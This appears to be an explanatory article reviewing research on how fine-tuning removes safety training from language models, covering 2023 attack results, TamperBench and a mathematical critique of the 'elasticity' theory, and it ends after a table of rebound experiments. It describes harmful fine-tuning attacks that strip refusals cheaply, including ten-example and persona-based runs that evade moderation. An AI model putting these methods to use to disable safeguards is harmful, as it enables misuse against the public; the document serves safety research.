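# Why safety training is easily undone: elasticity, shallow tokens and low-rank directions compared

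## How safety training works and how easily it is undone

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it in stages. Part of the later training, called safety training, teaches the assistant to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a fraud or a weapon. Safety training works reasonably well as long as nobody changes the model. But anyone who can train the model further can usually remove the refusals with a small set of examples and a small budget, and people sometimes weaken them by accident while teaching the model something harmless. Several research groups showed this in 2023. Researchers still disagree about why it happens, partly because they are not all answering the same question.

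### From base model to refusing assistant

Language models read and write text as tokens, pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and splits numbers into digits, so 512 becomes three tokens. These models are open-weight, meaning that Meta published their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and anyone can retrain or edit them. They became the standard subject of early experiments on how models stop refusing harmful requests.

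In pre-training, the first stage, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It is then penalized according to the probability it gave the token that actually came next, using the cross-entropy loss, −log p(next token | text so far). With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report doing this over 2 trillion tokens. The resulting base model can continue nearly any kind of text, including dangerous instructions, but it follows requests poorly and does not consistently refuse dangerous ones.

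The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training on a comparatively small dataset, here a collection of requests paired with good answers. The loss is the same as before, summed over the tokens of the answer. These answers can include refusals. One request in the Llama 2 data asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast of the user, and the paired answer declines and offers constructive feedback instead.

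The next stage is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher with the second model. Meta did this in rounds, collecting new comparisons as the assistant improved. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later and simpler method, drops the second model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

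Safety training uses far less data than pre-training. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the safety data behind the Llama 2 chat models at about 100,000 examples. At 300 tokens per example, which is only a rough guess, that makes 30 million tokens, or one for every 67,000 tokens of pre-training. The gap has not closed since. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully public training process with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training and another 100 billion of "midtraining" on selected material, followed by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The difference in training time is much smaller. The larger model took about 47 days up to the base model and about 9 days after it, though those 9 days include repeated runs to find good settings. The midtraining data also included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the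 model for the later stages. This makes it harder than it was for Llama 2 to separate what a model learned in pre-training from what it learned afterwards, which matters for any explanation that depends on the relative size of the two.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a model. For two models P and Q predicting the next token, it is the sum over all tokens of P(token) × log(P(token)/Q(token)). Suppose that after a harmful request, a safety-trained model assigns 90% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 10% to one that opens an answer, while the base model assigns 50% to each. The divergence of the trained model from the base model is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it depends on their order. Swapping the models in this example gives 0.51.

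Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that lowering the fine-tuning loss amounts to lowering the KL divergence between the model and the distribution of the training answers, because the two differ only by a constant set by the dataset. This objective does not take the model's earlier behavior into account. If someone fine-tunes an assistant on cooking recipes, the loss measures only how well the model predicts the recipes, and its refusals survive only to the extent that the changes made to fit the recipes happen to leave them intact.

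The last measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under an attack. For example, 33 harmful answers to 330 requests is a rate of 10%. Studies differ in how they identify harmful answers. Some ask another language model to judge each answer, and others search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and count every answer without one as a successful attack. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase matching misses refusals in fine-tuned models, to a degree that varies with each model's style. Rates based on phrase matching may therefore be too high, and comparisons of rates across studies need some care.

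### The demonstrations of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights private, but customers could pay to fine-tune it. The test set held 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share graded 5.

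Some of the training data was openly harmful. Another set consisted of ten conversations that cast the model as an obedient persona. They contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The rest came from Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary public datasets that people use to teach models to follow instructions.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
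|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 persona conversations (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents, and the one on Llama took five weight updates. In a follow-up paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tracked a 100-example attack on the same Llama model step by step. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

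The results in the lower rows of the table are less dramatic but in some ways harder to explain. Harmful examples teach the behaviour that then appears, whereas Alpaca and Dolly are datasets meant to make a model more useful. Yet benign fine-tuning on them (training on harmless data for an ordinary purpose) raised the harmfulness rate in every case the team tried. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently got harmful responses more often than other requests.

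Yang and colleagues tested how general the weakness was by training eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each. They then measured violations on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, categories they had kept out of the training data. The models violated the rules on 0% to 25.5% of the questions before this training and on 98% to 99.5% afterwards. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 50 examples were enough to produce a violation rate of 93%. The effect was evidently much broader than the examples themselves. They were all in English, yet the same model's violation rate on Chinese translations of the questions rose from 19.5% to 98.5%.

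The attacked models also stayed competent. Across six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, the average score of the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 55.8 to 55.1, and several of the other models improved slightly.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that safety training can also be undone in the largest Llama 2 chat model, with one graphics processor and a budget under $200. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. The team detected refusals by matching phrases, but a person also read all of the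 altered model's answers on this test, and the count of 5 includes refusals that only the reader caught. The effect carried over less completely to questions about copyright, a topic absent from the training data. Adding those 103 questions raised the altered model's overall refusal rate from 0.6% to 1.9%.

### Whether newer models hold up better

The 2023 experiments tested models that are now old, and developers have had three years to respond. The broadest check of 2026 suggests that little has changed for open-weight models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had built-in defences. It tried many settings for each pairing of model and attack, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a knowledge test. Each answer was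 graded from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was, so the resulting score is not the share of requests answered. Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most damaging attack. Larger models were no more resistant in preliminary runs, where a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion scored 0.93. The largest open-weight models in use are much bigger than these, but the results give no sign that size protects a model.

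The milder effect of harmless data persists too. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, Hossain and colleagues report an average score of 0.35 after benign fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Both models ended every sequence with a higher attack success rate than they started with.

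The size of this accidental damage is still unsettled. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found it comparatively modest for ordinary datasets, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to 67% after only 100 Alpaca examples, and hardly any further rise after 5,000. In that experiment the researchers had safety-trained a Llama 3.1 base model themselves, using DPO, so the result may apply more to light safety training than to the chat models that companies release. A good explanation should still allow for both outcomes.

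### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Why is safety training so fragile?" can mean at least three things, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

One question is where safety training changes the model. Researchers can compare the outputs of the safety-trained model and the base model to find the token positions where they differ. They can also look inside the model, at its weights or its activations (the internal values it computes while reading a request). The answers can be compatible, since a small change in the weights could alter a single pattern of activation, which could in turn alter only the opening words of a reply.

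Knowing where safety is located in a model's responses does not explain why later training removes the refusals. If safety depended entirely on the opening words of a response, that would explain why an attack aimed at those words takes little effort, but it would not by itself explain why training on programming should disturb them. That explanation also requires a claim about the training process, including which way the updates push, how strongly, and what, if anything, counteracts them.

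A model that has lost its refusals has not necessarily gone back to being the base model. Ji and colleagues call such a return "inverse alignment". Suppose a starting model is aligned on one dataset, then trained on a second, much smaller one. Inverse alignment has occurred if the result lies within a small distance ε of the starting model, by some chosen measure. The experiments of 2023 come close to satisfying this definition if the measure is the refusal rate, but mostly do not if it is behaviour as a whole. Yang and colleagues found that their attacked models still followed ordinary instructions about as well as they had before the attack, whereas base models follow instructions poorly.

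Harmful fine-tuning can make a chat model give harmful answers more often than its base model does. On the same 330 requests, the 2024 study by Qi, Panda and colleagues recorded harmful answers 68.6% of the time from the Llama 2 base model and 87.9% of the time from the chat model after six updates of harmful fine-tuning. Part of that gap presumably arises because the base model is worse at following instructions, which is itself a difference between the two models. When Hossain and colleagues attacked base and chat versions of Llama 3, the two refused at similar rates afterwards, but the chat versions scored as more harmful because they gave better answers. In the Qwen3 family, the base versions scored as more harmful. A chat model that stops refusing has therefore not necessarily returned to its base state, and an explanation that predicts such a return needs other evidence.

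There are four proposed explanations for why safety training is easily undone. Ji and colleagues at Peking University propose elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pre-training distribution because there is so much more pre-training data than safety data. Qi, Panda and colleagues propose the shallow-alignment account, which resembles the older "superficial alignment hypothesis". On this account, safety training mainly changes the predictions for the first few output tokens, so a few updates can change them back. The low-rank account ties refusal to a few directions or weights inside the model. It draws on a result, summarised by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, that removing a single direction nearly eliminated refusals in 13 open models. The simplest account is that ordinary fine-tuning dynamics are enough to undo safety training. For instance, Wang and colleagues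 argue that harmless examples can train the same switch from refusing to answering that harmful ones do.

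## Elasticity: the compression argument and its premises

Elasticity is the most ambitious of the four explanations, because Ji and colleagues derive it from a theorem that should apply to any language model trained on a lot of one kind of text and a little of another. They first published the argument in June 2024, and the paper won a Best Paper award at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2025 meeting. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text and compare how well it compresses its pre-training data and its safety data after a little new data is added. They conclude that the effect on the safety data is far larger, by roughly the ratio of pre-training data to safety data.

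That ratio is correct within the paper's simplified model. However, the stated assumptions do not imply the direction of the change, which is what would make a language model "spring back". The simplified model is also a poor match for how people fine-tune in practice.

### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard method, uses the model's probabilities to encode text as a string of bits, with about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. A token with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a token with probability 0.01 takes about 6.6. Anyone with the same model can decode the string and recover the text exactly. The average number of bits per token is the cross-entropy loss of pre-training, measured with base-2 instead of natural logarithms, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the string.

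Shannon's source coding theorem sets a lower limit on the average length of a lossless code. For text drawn from a distribution P, that limit is the entropy of P, −Σ p log p. If the code is based on a model's predicted distribution Q instead, the average length is −Σ p log q, which exceeds the entropy by the KL divergence of P from Q. The compression rate is the encoded length divided by the original length, so a lower rate means better compression. If 1,000 binary tokens shrink to 400 bits, for example, the rate is 0.4.

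All of this is standard and hard to dispute, and it only changes the units. Ji and colleagues could have proved their results about compression rates in terms of training loss instead, so any new conclusion has to come from the assumptions they add.

### The token tree and the pruned code

To simplify the mathematics, Ji and colleagues assume a vocabulary of just two tokens, 0 and 1, which lets them draw any dataset as a tree. Each step down from the root adds a token, and each response ends at a leaf whose weight is that response's share of the dataset. Suppose a dataset holds four responses: 00, 00, 01 and 1. The leaf for 00 has weight 0.5, and the leaves for 01 and 1 have weight 0.25 each. The branching point for responses that begin with 0 has weight 0.75, the sum of the weights of the leaves below it. In this picture, training means learning the weights.

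A model with finitely many parameters cannot learn the weights at every depth of the tree, so the team assumes that it learns the top d layers perfectly and that d grows with the size of the model. Compression cuts the tree off below layer d and then applies Huffman coding, which gives common responses short codewords. In the example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 for the responses 00, 01 and 1 give an average length of 1.5 bits, which equals the entropy. A response longer than d tokens is compressed in segments of at most d tokens, and its expected compressed length is the number of segments times the entropy of the pruned tree.

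In this account, each segment has the same expected code length whatever came before it, although most of what a language model does is use earlier text to predict later text. The tree also contains responses without the requests that prompted them, so it has no obvious way to represent how a safety-trained model answers harmful and harmless requests differently.

When a model is trained on several datasets, it learns their pooled weights, with each dataset counting in proportion to its size. Suppose a refusal has weight 0.9 in the safety data and 0.5 in a pre-training set ten times as large. Its pooled weight is (10 × 0.5 + 0.9)/11, or about 0.54. The compression rate on any one dataset is its encoded length under a code built for the whole pool.

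### Inverse alignment and elasticity

The theory has two central definitions. Inverse alignment is the return of an aligned model to within a chosen distance ε of its starting point. A starting model has elasticity with respect to an alignment dataset D_a if some "algorithmically simple" operation and some much smaller dataset D_b bring the aligned model back to within a fixed distance ε₀ of the starting model. Ji and colleagues do not define "algorithmically simple". They measure distance by compression rate, which is a rather loose measure because two models can compress a dataset equally well while making different predictions about it.

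Read literally, elasticity means that some small dataset can return the model to its earlier state, and an attacker may have designed that dataset for the purpose. The team also describes elasticity as a tendency to revert under further fine-tuning. This is a much stronger claim, because it concerns where a model goes when nobody is steering it back, and the definition does not contain it. The definition does not mention the pre-training data and compares only the sizes of D_a and D_b, so the theorem has to supply the link between the amount of pre-training data and a pull towards the pre-trained state.

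### The theorem and its revision

The theorem involves a large pre-training dataset, a smaller safety dataset, and a still smaller dataset that arrives afterwards. Let k and t be the sizes of the pre-training data and the new data, each divided by the size of the safety data, so k is large and t is small. The model learns the pooled weights of all three, and the theorem describes how its compression of the pre-training data and of the safety data changes as t grows.

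Some datasets are easier to compress than others, so Ji and colleagues compare each compression rate, γ, with log M, the code length of a response if all M leaves of the pruned tree were equally likely. An earlier version of the paper defines the "normalized compression rate" as log M − γ. This is the code length saved relative to the equal-likelihood case, so a higher value means better compression, but in the accompanying text Ji and colleagues treat smaller values as better.

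The mix-up affects the main result. In Theorem 3.2 of that version, both normalized rates rise as new data arrive, and the safety data's rate rises about k times as fast. Under the definition as written, this would mean that a little unrelated data improves the compression of both datasets. The text instead takes it to mean that new data worsen the compression of both, with an effect about k times as large on the safety data. The paper's argument that alignment is fragile relies on this second reading.

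A July 2025 revision changes the definition to γ − log M, for which smaller values really are better, and changes the theorem. In the new theorem, the normalized rate for the pre-training data falls, the rate for the safety data rises, and the ratio between the two changes is −k. As new data arrive, the model gets slightly better at predicting its pre-training text and much worse at predicting its safety text. At Llama 2's ratio of very roughly 67,000 to 1, a change that raises the safety rate by 0.1 would lower the pre-training rate by only about 0.0000015.

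### The spring analogy

The name "elasticity" comes from a comparison with two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, both springs carry the same force F. By Hooke's law each stretches by F divided by its stiffness, so a spring ten times as stiff stretches a tenth as far. Ji and colleagues let the size of a dataset stand for stiffness, and let the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset stand for the stretch:

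F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔD_KL

The product comes out the same for the pre-training data and the safety data, and the team calls it the elastic force. (The divergence that matches the compression rate is that of the data from the model. The paper writes the two in the opposite order, which in general gives a different number.)

The spring analogy fits the earlier theorem better than the revised one. Springs joined end to end all lengthen when pulled, but in the revised theorem the model moves closer to one dataset and further from the other. The revised paper avoids this mismatch by using only the absolute value of the change. This preserves the formula but discards the sign, which shows whether the model is moving back toward its pre-trained state or away from it.

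### Checking the theorem

No one appears to have published a reply to the proof, but the result can be checked with a little algebra. The calculation below and its numerical results do not come from the paper. The calculation uses only the pooled model already described.

Multiply the probability of each leaf by the number of leaves, so that the average leaf has a mass of 1 in every dataset. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the masses of a leaf in the pre-training data, the safety data and the new data. In the pool, the leaf has mass

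(kX₁ + X₂ + tX₃) / (k + 1 + t).

Let f₁ be the average over leaves of X₁ times the logarithm of this pooled mass, and let f₂ be the same with X₂ in place of X₁. A higher f means a shorter code for that dataset. When the new data first begin to arrive, at t = 0, the two quantities change at the rates

f₁′ = E[X₁X₃/(kX₁ + X₂)] − 1/(k + 1)

f₂′ = E[X₂X₃/(kX₁ + X₂)] − 1/(k + 1),

where E stands for the average over leaves. Multiply f₁′ by k and add f₂′. The factor kX₁ + X₂ cancels, and what remains is E[X₃] − 1, which is zero. Therefore

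k f₁′ + f₂′ = 0.

So if the compression of one dataset improves, the compression of the other must get worse, and the change for the safety data is k times as large. Theorem 3.2 cannot be right, because it has both moving in the same direction. The revised theorem correctly gives the ratio as −k.

The ratio arises because the model already has the best possible code for the pool of pre-training and safety data before the new data arrive. A very small change to an optimal code leaves average compression across the pool the same, so any gain on one dataset is matched by a loss on the other, with each weighted by dataset size. The same would hold for any model fitted to any mixture of data, not just for language models or alignment.

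Under its own assumptions, the revised theorem gets the ratio right but the direction wrong. Ji and colleagues assume that the masses in the different datasets are independent and follow a Pareto distribution, a standard choice for quantities where a few values are very large. In both the original and revised proofs, they calculate the change for the pre-training data by replacing kX₁ + X₂ with kX₁, on the grounds that k is large. This drops a term of order 1/k². Their answer, 1/(k(k + 1)) in the units used here, is also of order 1/k², so they cannot safely ignore the dropped term. Restoring it reverses the sign, and the leading term becomes −1/(k²(α² − 1)), where α is the shape parameter of the Pareto distribution.

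If k = 10 and every mass is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, independently in each dataset, then f₁′ is −0.0020 and f₂′ is +0.0203. In this example, new data unrelated to either dataset make the model slightly worse at compressing its pre-training data and better at compressing its safety data, which is the opposite of elasticity.

Unrelated new data help the safety data whenever X₁ and X₂ are independent and have the same distribution, Pareto or otherwise, as long as the masses vary at all. Under these conditions, a leaf with masses a and b is as likely as one with the two swapped. When k is greater than 1, the sum a/(kb + a) + b/(ka + b) is never less than 2/(k + 1), and equals it only when a = b. Intuitively, unrelated data spread a little probability over leaves that had little in the pool. Because the pool is almost entirely pre-training text, these are mostly leaves that are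 rare in pre-training, where added probability helps the safety data more.

The result changes when the new data are the opposite of the safety data. Suppose X₂ is either 0 or 2, and X₃ is 2 when X₂ is 0 and 0 when X₂ is 2. The new data then contain only responses that the safety data lack, much as a set of harmful answers contains no refusals. With k = 10 again, f₁′ is +0.0091 and f₂′ is −0.0909, which is the pattern that elasticity requires.

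### A version that gives the right direction

The project's web page from Peking University has a third form of the theorem, with a more realistic pre-training set made of three equal parts: one distributed like the safety data, one like the new data, and one like neither. The stated conclusion is the same as in the July 2025 revision, but this time its direction holds, at least in the cases that are easy to check. With k = 10 and independent masses of 0.5 or 1.5 for the three parts, the pre-training data gain 0.0008 and the safety data lose 0.0083. The signs are the same for any independent, identically distributed masses once k is large.

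| New data | Pre-training data, f₁′ | Safety data, f₂′ | Compressed better afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to both datasets | −0.0020 | +0.0203 | Safety data |
| Opposed to the safety data | +0.0091 | −0.0909 | Pre-training data |
| Resembling one part of a mixed pre-training set | +0.0008 | −0.0083 | Pre-training data |

In all these cases, the safety data lose if the average of X₂X₃/Y is below 1 and gain if it is above 1, where Y is the mass of a leaf in the pool before the new data arrive. This average measures how far the new data and the safety data favour the same responses, and it counts responses that are unlikely in the pool more heavily. It is zero for data opposed to the safety data, because the two do not overlap. Data that resemble an ordinary part of pre-training mostly add mass where the pool already has it, which dilutes the small extra mass that safety training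 gave to refusals.

A different spring analogy has a ring on a table, held by a stiff spring attached to a pre-training peg and a weak one attached to a safety peg. The ring rests close to the pre-training peg. If a third, very weak spring connects the ring to a new peg, the ring moves roughly towards that peg. It moves away from the safety peg if the new peg is on the far side of the pre-training peg, and towards the safety peg if the new peg is near it. The stiffness of the pre-training spring limits how far the ring can move but does not determine the direction.

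The third version is therefore the most useful of the three, since much ordinary fine-tuning data resembles something in pre-training. It could even explain some accidental loss of refusals. Fine-tuning on recipes or programming exercises could move a model slightly towards its base state because pre-training included similar text. But the drift would then come from the content of the new data. Refusals collected from the same source would move the model the other way, even though the amount of pre-training was the same.

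### Pooled data as a stand-in for training in stages

Every version of the theorem assumes that training on datasets one after another has the same effect as training on all of them together. Ji and colleagues say that one can equivalently view the training stages as joint compression of all the datasets. The assumption is not a good approximation for the fine-tuning described so far, and its error is easy to estimate.

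Before any new data is added, the pool contains only the pre-training and safety data. If a refusal again has weight 0.9 in the safety data and 0.5 in pre-training, but the pre-training data is about 67,000 times larger, as for Llama 2, the pooled weight is 0.500006. A model trained on this pool would hardly have learned to refuse, whereas the Llama 2 chat models refused nearly every harmful request. Safety training works in practice because it comes last and its data isn't mixed with the pre-training data.

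Pre-training text seems to contain few harmful requests in chat format, so even a small amount of safety data could dominate the model's behaviour in that setting. The ratio that matters is therefore that of relevant pre-training text to safety text, which may be far below 67,000 and could even be less than 1. This makes the argument from volume much weaker. If the full ratio did apply, it would be difficult to explain how the model learned to refuse.

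The predicted effect of new data is also much too small. In the pool, adding new data can reduce the mass of a leaf by at most a factor of 1 + t/(k + 1), because all the existing examples remain. The code length of any response that fits on the pruned tree can therefore rise by no more than log(1 + t/(k + 1)). For ten examples of 300 tokens each, compared with 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, the maximum increase is about 1.5 billionths, in the natural-log units of the training loss. Counting repeated passes over the examples as new data multiplies this by a small number. Yet ten harmful examples were enough to undo much of a Llama 2 chat model's safety training. The theorem shows that one change is far larger than another, but both are negligible in the pooled model, so it cannot explain why so little data is enough.

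Even the ratio may not hold in practice, because it depends on the model having reached the best compromise between pre-training and safety data. If safety training instead continued until the loss on the safety data reached its minimum, a tiny further change to the model would barely affect that loss but could change the loss on the pre-training data more noticeably. This is the reverse of what the theorem predicts. Real safety training stops short of that minimum, so neither the predicted ratio nor its reverse is guaranteed.

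In the pooled model, all the springs also stay attached to the ring. In ordinary fine-tuning only the new spring does, because the loss covers only the new examples. Any pull towards the base model would have to come from somewhere else, such as the new examples themselves or the structure that pre-training left in the weights. Such a pull may well exist, but the compression argument can't establish it because it includes neither weights nor training steps.

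Pooling is more reasonable when developers mix their data, as in the midtraining stage of Olmo 3, or when a defence keeps adding safety examples during later fine-tuning. In both cases, the relative amounts of data in the mixture matter.

### Independence, the Pareto assumption and volume

The assumption of independence fails in the case that matters most. People who want to remove refusals choose examples that contradict the safety data, so the two datasets are strongly related. This helps the case for elasticity, because the first two versions of the theorem imply the opposite effect when the data are independent. Ji and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty in an appendix, where they note that real datasets often share features, which makes it hard to apply a theory that assumes independent and differently distributed ones. They present this as an obstacle to building algorithms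 from the theory, but it also affects what the theorem can explain.

They name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory, and support the assumption by citing George Zipf's work on language, among other sources. It matters less than they suggest. The relation k f₁′ + f₂′ = 0 holds for any masses with the same average, so the size ratio does not require a Pareto distribution, and another distribution would not correct the direction of the result as long as the datasets stay independent.

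The assumed Pareto distribution has a minimum value c, and an average mass of 1 requires c = (α − 1)/α, which is always below 1. The paper requires both α and c to be "sufficiently large", which is impossible for c. If α is 10, then c is 0.9, and every possible response in every dataset would have at least 90% of the average probability. In real text, most strings of tokens almost never occur. Every dataset would also have to include both harmful answers and refusals, so the clearest kind of opposition between safety data and new data could not arise.

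In the pooled model, a dataset's influence depends on its size and on which responses it contains. In fine-tuning, it also depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the order of the stages, and how badly the model initially predicts each example. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) addresses this last factor by extending the elasticity framework to single training examples. It proposes that the examples most likely to trigger a return to pre-trained behaviour are those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted. These examples produce the largest gradients, so they change the weights most. This mismatch seems a more promising candidate for the cause than the total number of tokens. The proposal also changes the theory considerably, because two datasets of the same size could then have very different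 effects.

The compression argument therefore supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. If a model sits at the best compromise between a large dataset and a small one, any slight disturbance will change its fit to the small one far more than its fit to the large one, in proportion to their sizes. The disturbance will favour the large dataset when the new data conflict with the small one, or resemble parts of the large one that the small one does not cover. The theorem does not settle whether real models, which are trained in stages, have a further tendency to return to their pre-trained state, which is an empirical question.

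## Resistance and rebound: what the experiments show

Ji and colleagues support the compression argument with two kinds of experiment, whose results could hold even if the theorem fails. One shows resistance, meaning that a partly fine-tuned model is easier to train back towards its earlier state than to train further. The other shows rebound, meaning that a model with more safety training loses it faster when trained in the opposite direction. Both effects appear consistently in their results, but neither experiment separates a pull towards the pre-trained state from other possible causes. A later study also found traces of fine-tuning that such a pull should have erased.

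### The resistance test

The team fine-tuned a base model on one pass through a dataset, saving checkpoints θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ after each successive third. They then had each checkpoint answer a set of prompts kept out of training. They trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers to test the forward direction, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers to test the backward direction. They took a lower training loss to mean that the model moved more easily in that direction.

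They did this with three base models and three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and the safe answers in BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled safe or unsafe. The last column below averages the gap between forward and backward losses over all three pairs of checkpoints.

| Dataset | Base model | Backward, θ₂ to θ₁ | Forward, θ₁ to θ₂ | Average gap, all pairs |
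|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama 2 7B | 0.1589 | 0.2018 | 0.043 |
| Alpaca | Llama 2 13B | 0.1772 | 0.1958 | 0.032 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 0.2540 | 0.2573 | 0.041 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.1909 | 0.2069 | 0.023 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 13B | 0.1704 | 0.1830 | 0.028 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.2118 | 0.2256 | 0.024 |
| BeaverTails | Llama 2 7B | 0.2730 | 0.2809 | 0.005 |
| BeaverTails | Llama 2 13B | 0.2419 | 0.2439 | 0.006 |
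| BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B | 0.2097 | 0.2156 | 0.030 |

The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, although the comparisons share checkpoints and so are not independent. The gaps are smallest on safety data, where the theory matters most. For the two Llama 2 models they average about 2% of the loss, and the published figures have no error bars, so it is unclear whether differences this small would hold with a different random seed.

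### Whether predictability explains the gaps

The two directions use different training data, and some data are easier to predict than others. The loss includes the entropy of the training answers as well as the KL divergence, and only the divergence measures how much the model still has to learn.

Suppose an earlier checkpoint gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, while a later checkpoint splits 90% to 10%. The entropies are 0.20 and 0.33. Even a perfect copy of each would have a lower loss on the earlier checkpoint's answers, without any resistance. The bias could also run the other way, since fine-tuning often narrows the range of a model's answers, which makes the later checkpoint's answers easier to predict. The table reports losses without entropies, so it cannot separate the effect of resistance from that of entropy.

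The same table allows a cleaner comparison that the paper does not make. Both θ₁ and θ₃ were trained on the answers of θ₂, with θ₁ moving forward and θ₃ moving back. Because the target is the same, its entropy cancels when the two losses are compared. The backward loss is lower in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 on average over all nine, so entropy probably does not account for the whole effect.

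Distance might explain why the backward move is easier. When two checkpoints learned from the same target and lay on the same side of it, the one further away had the higher loss in 15 of 18 cases. Fine-tuning usually changes a model most at the start, so θ₁ may be further from θ₂ than θ₃ is, which would make the backward move shorter.

Ji and colleagues also repeated the test on Llama 2 7B using KL divergence, which removes the entropy term. For θ₁ and θ₂, the divergence was 0.4568 in the forward direction and 0.2796 in the backward direction. For θ₂ and θ₃, it was 0.3778 and 0.2752. This is better evidence than the losses, but it covers only one base model and does not show how far apart the checkpoints were to begin with.

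An appendix considers whether ordinary transfer learning could explain resistance. The team argues that if it did, θ₂ should learn the answers of θ₃ more easily than θ₁ does, because θ₂ has already seen more of the same data. They say the Alpaca results do not show this pattern. That is true for two of the three models, but the third does show it, as do all six combinations of model and dataset outside Alpaca.

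Another limitation is that the earliest checkpoint had already been trained on a third of the fine-tuning data, so moving back to it is not the same as returning to the base model. The results suggest that a model can recover a recent state more easily than it can reach a new one, but they do not show that the pre-trained state is special.

### The rebound test

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. In one version, the examples were favourable and unfavourable IMDb film reviews. The model had to continue a review from its first two to eight tokens, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. In the other version, the examples were safe and unsafe BeaverTails answers, and a separate model scored the safety of each reply.

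Models with more positive training began with better scores, but their scores fell faster once the negative training started. The decline then slowed and levelled off. The team attributes the fast phase to rebound, because the model is still far from its pre-trained distribution, and the slow phase to resistance, because the model is by then close to that distribution.

The curves crossed, so models with more positive training ended with worse scores after the same negative training. This is more informative than their faster fall, which is unsurprising given their higher starting point. If each batch of negative examples removed half of a model's remaining height above some floor, a model 80 points above the floor would lose 40 points while a model 40 points above it lost 20, but the higher model would never end up below the other.

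Elasticity could cause the crossing, but so could familiarity with the format. A model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has learned a lot about how reviews are written, so it may need fewer examples to learn to write unfavourable ones. Training a comparison model on 10,000 neutral reviews first would help separate these explanations.

The most direct evidence comes from a version of the safety experiment that used KL divergence to measure distance from the base model. The team trained each safety-tuned model on unsafe answers until this divergence fell below 0.01, and counted the examples this took.

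| Safe examples first | Llama 2 7B: divergence, then unsafe examples needed | Gemma 2B: divergence, then unsafe examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.21, 961 | 0.18, 923 |
| 2,000 | 0.22, 844 | 0.21, 853 |
| 5,000 | 0.26, 801 | 0.24, 709 |
| 10,000 | 0.27, 729 | 0.25, 598 |

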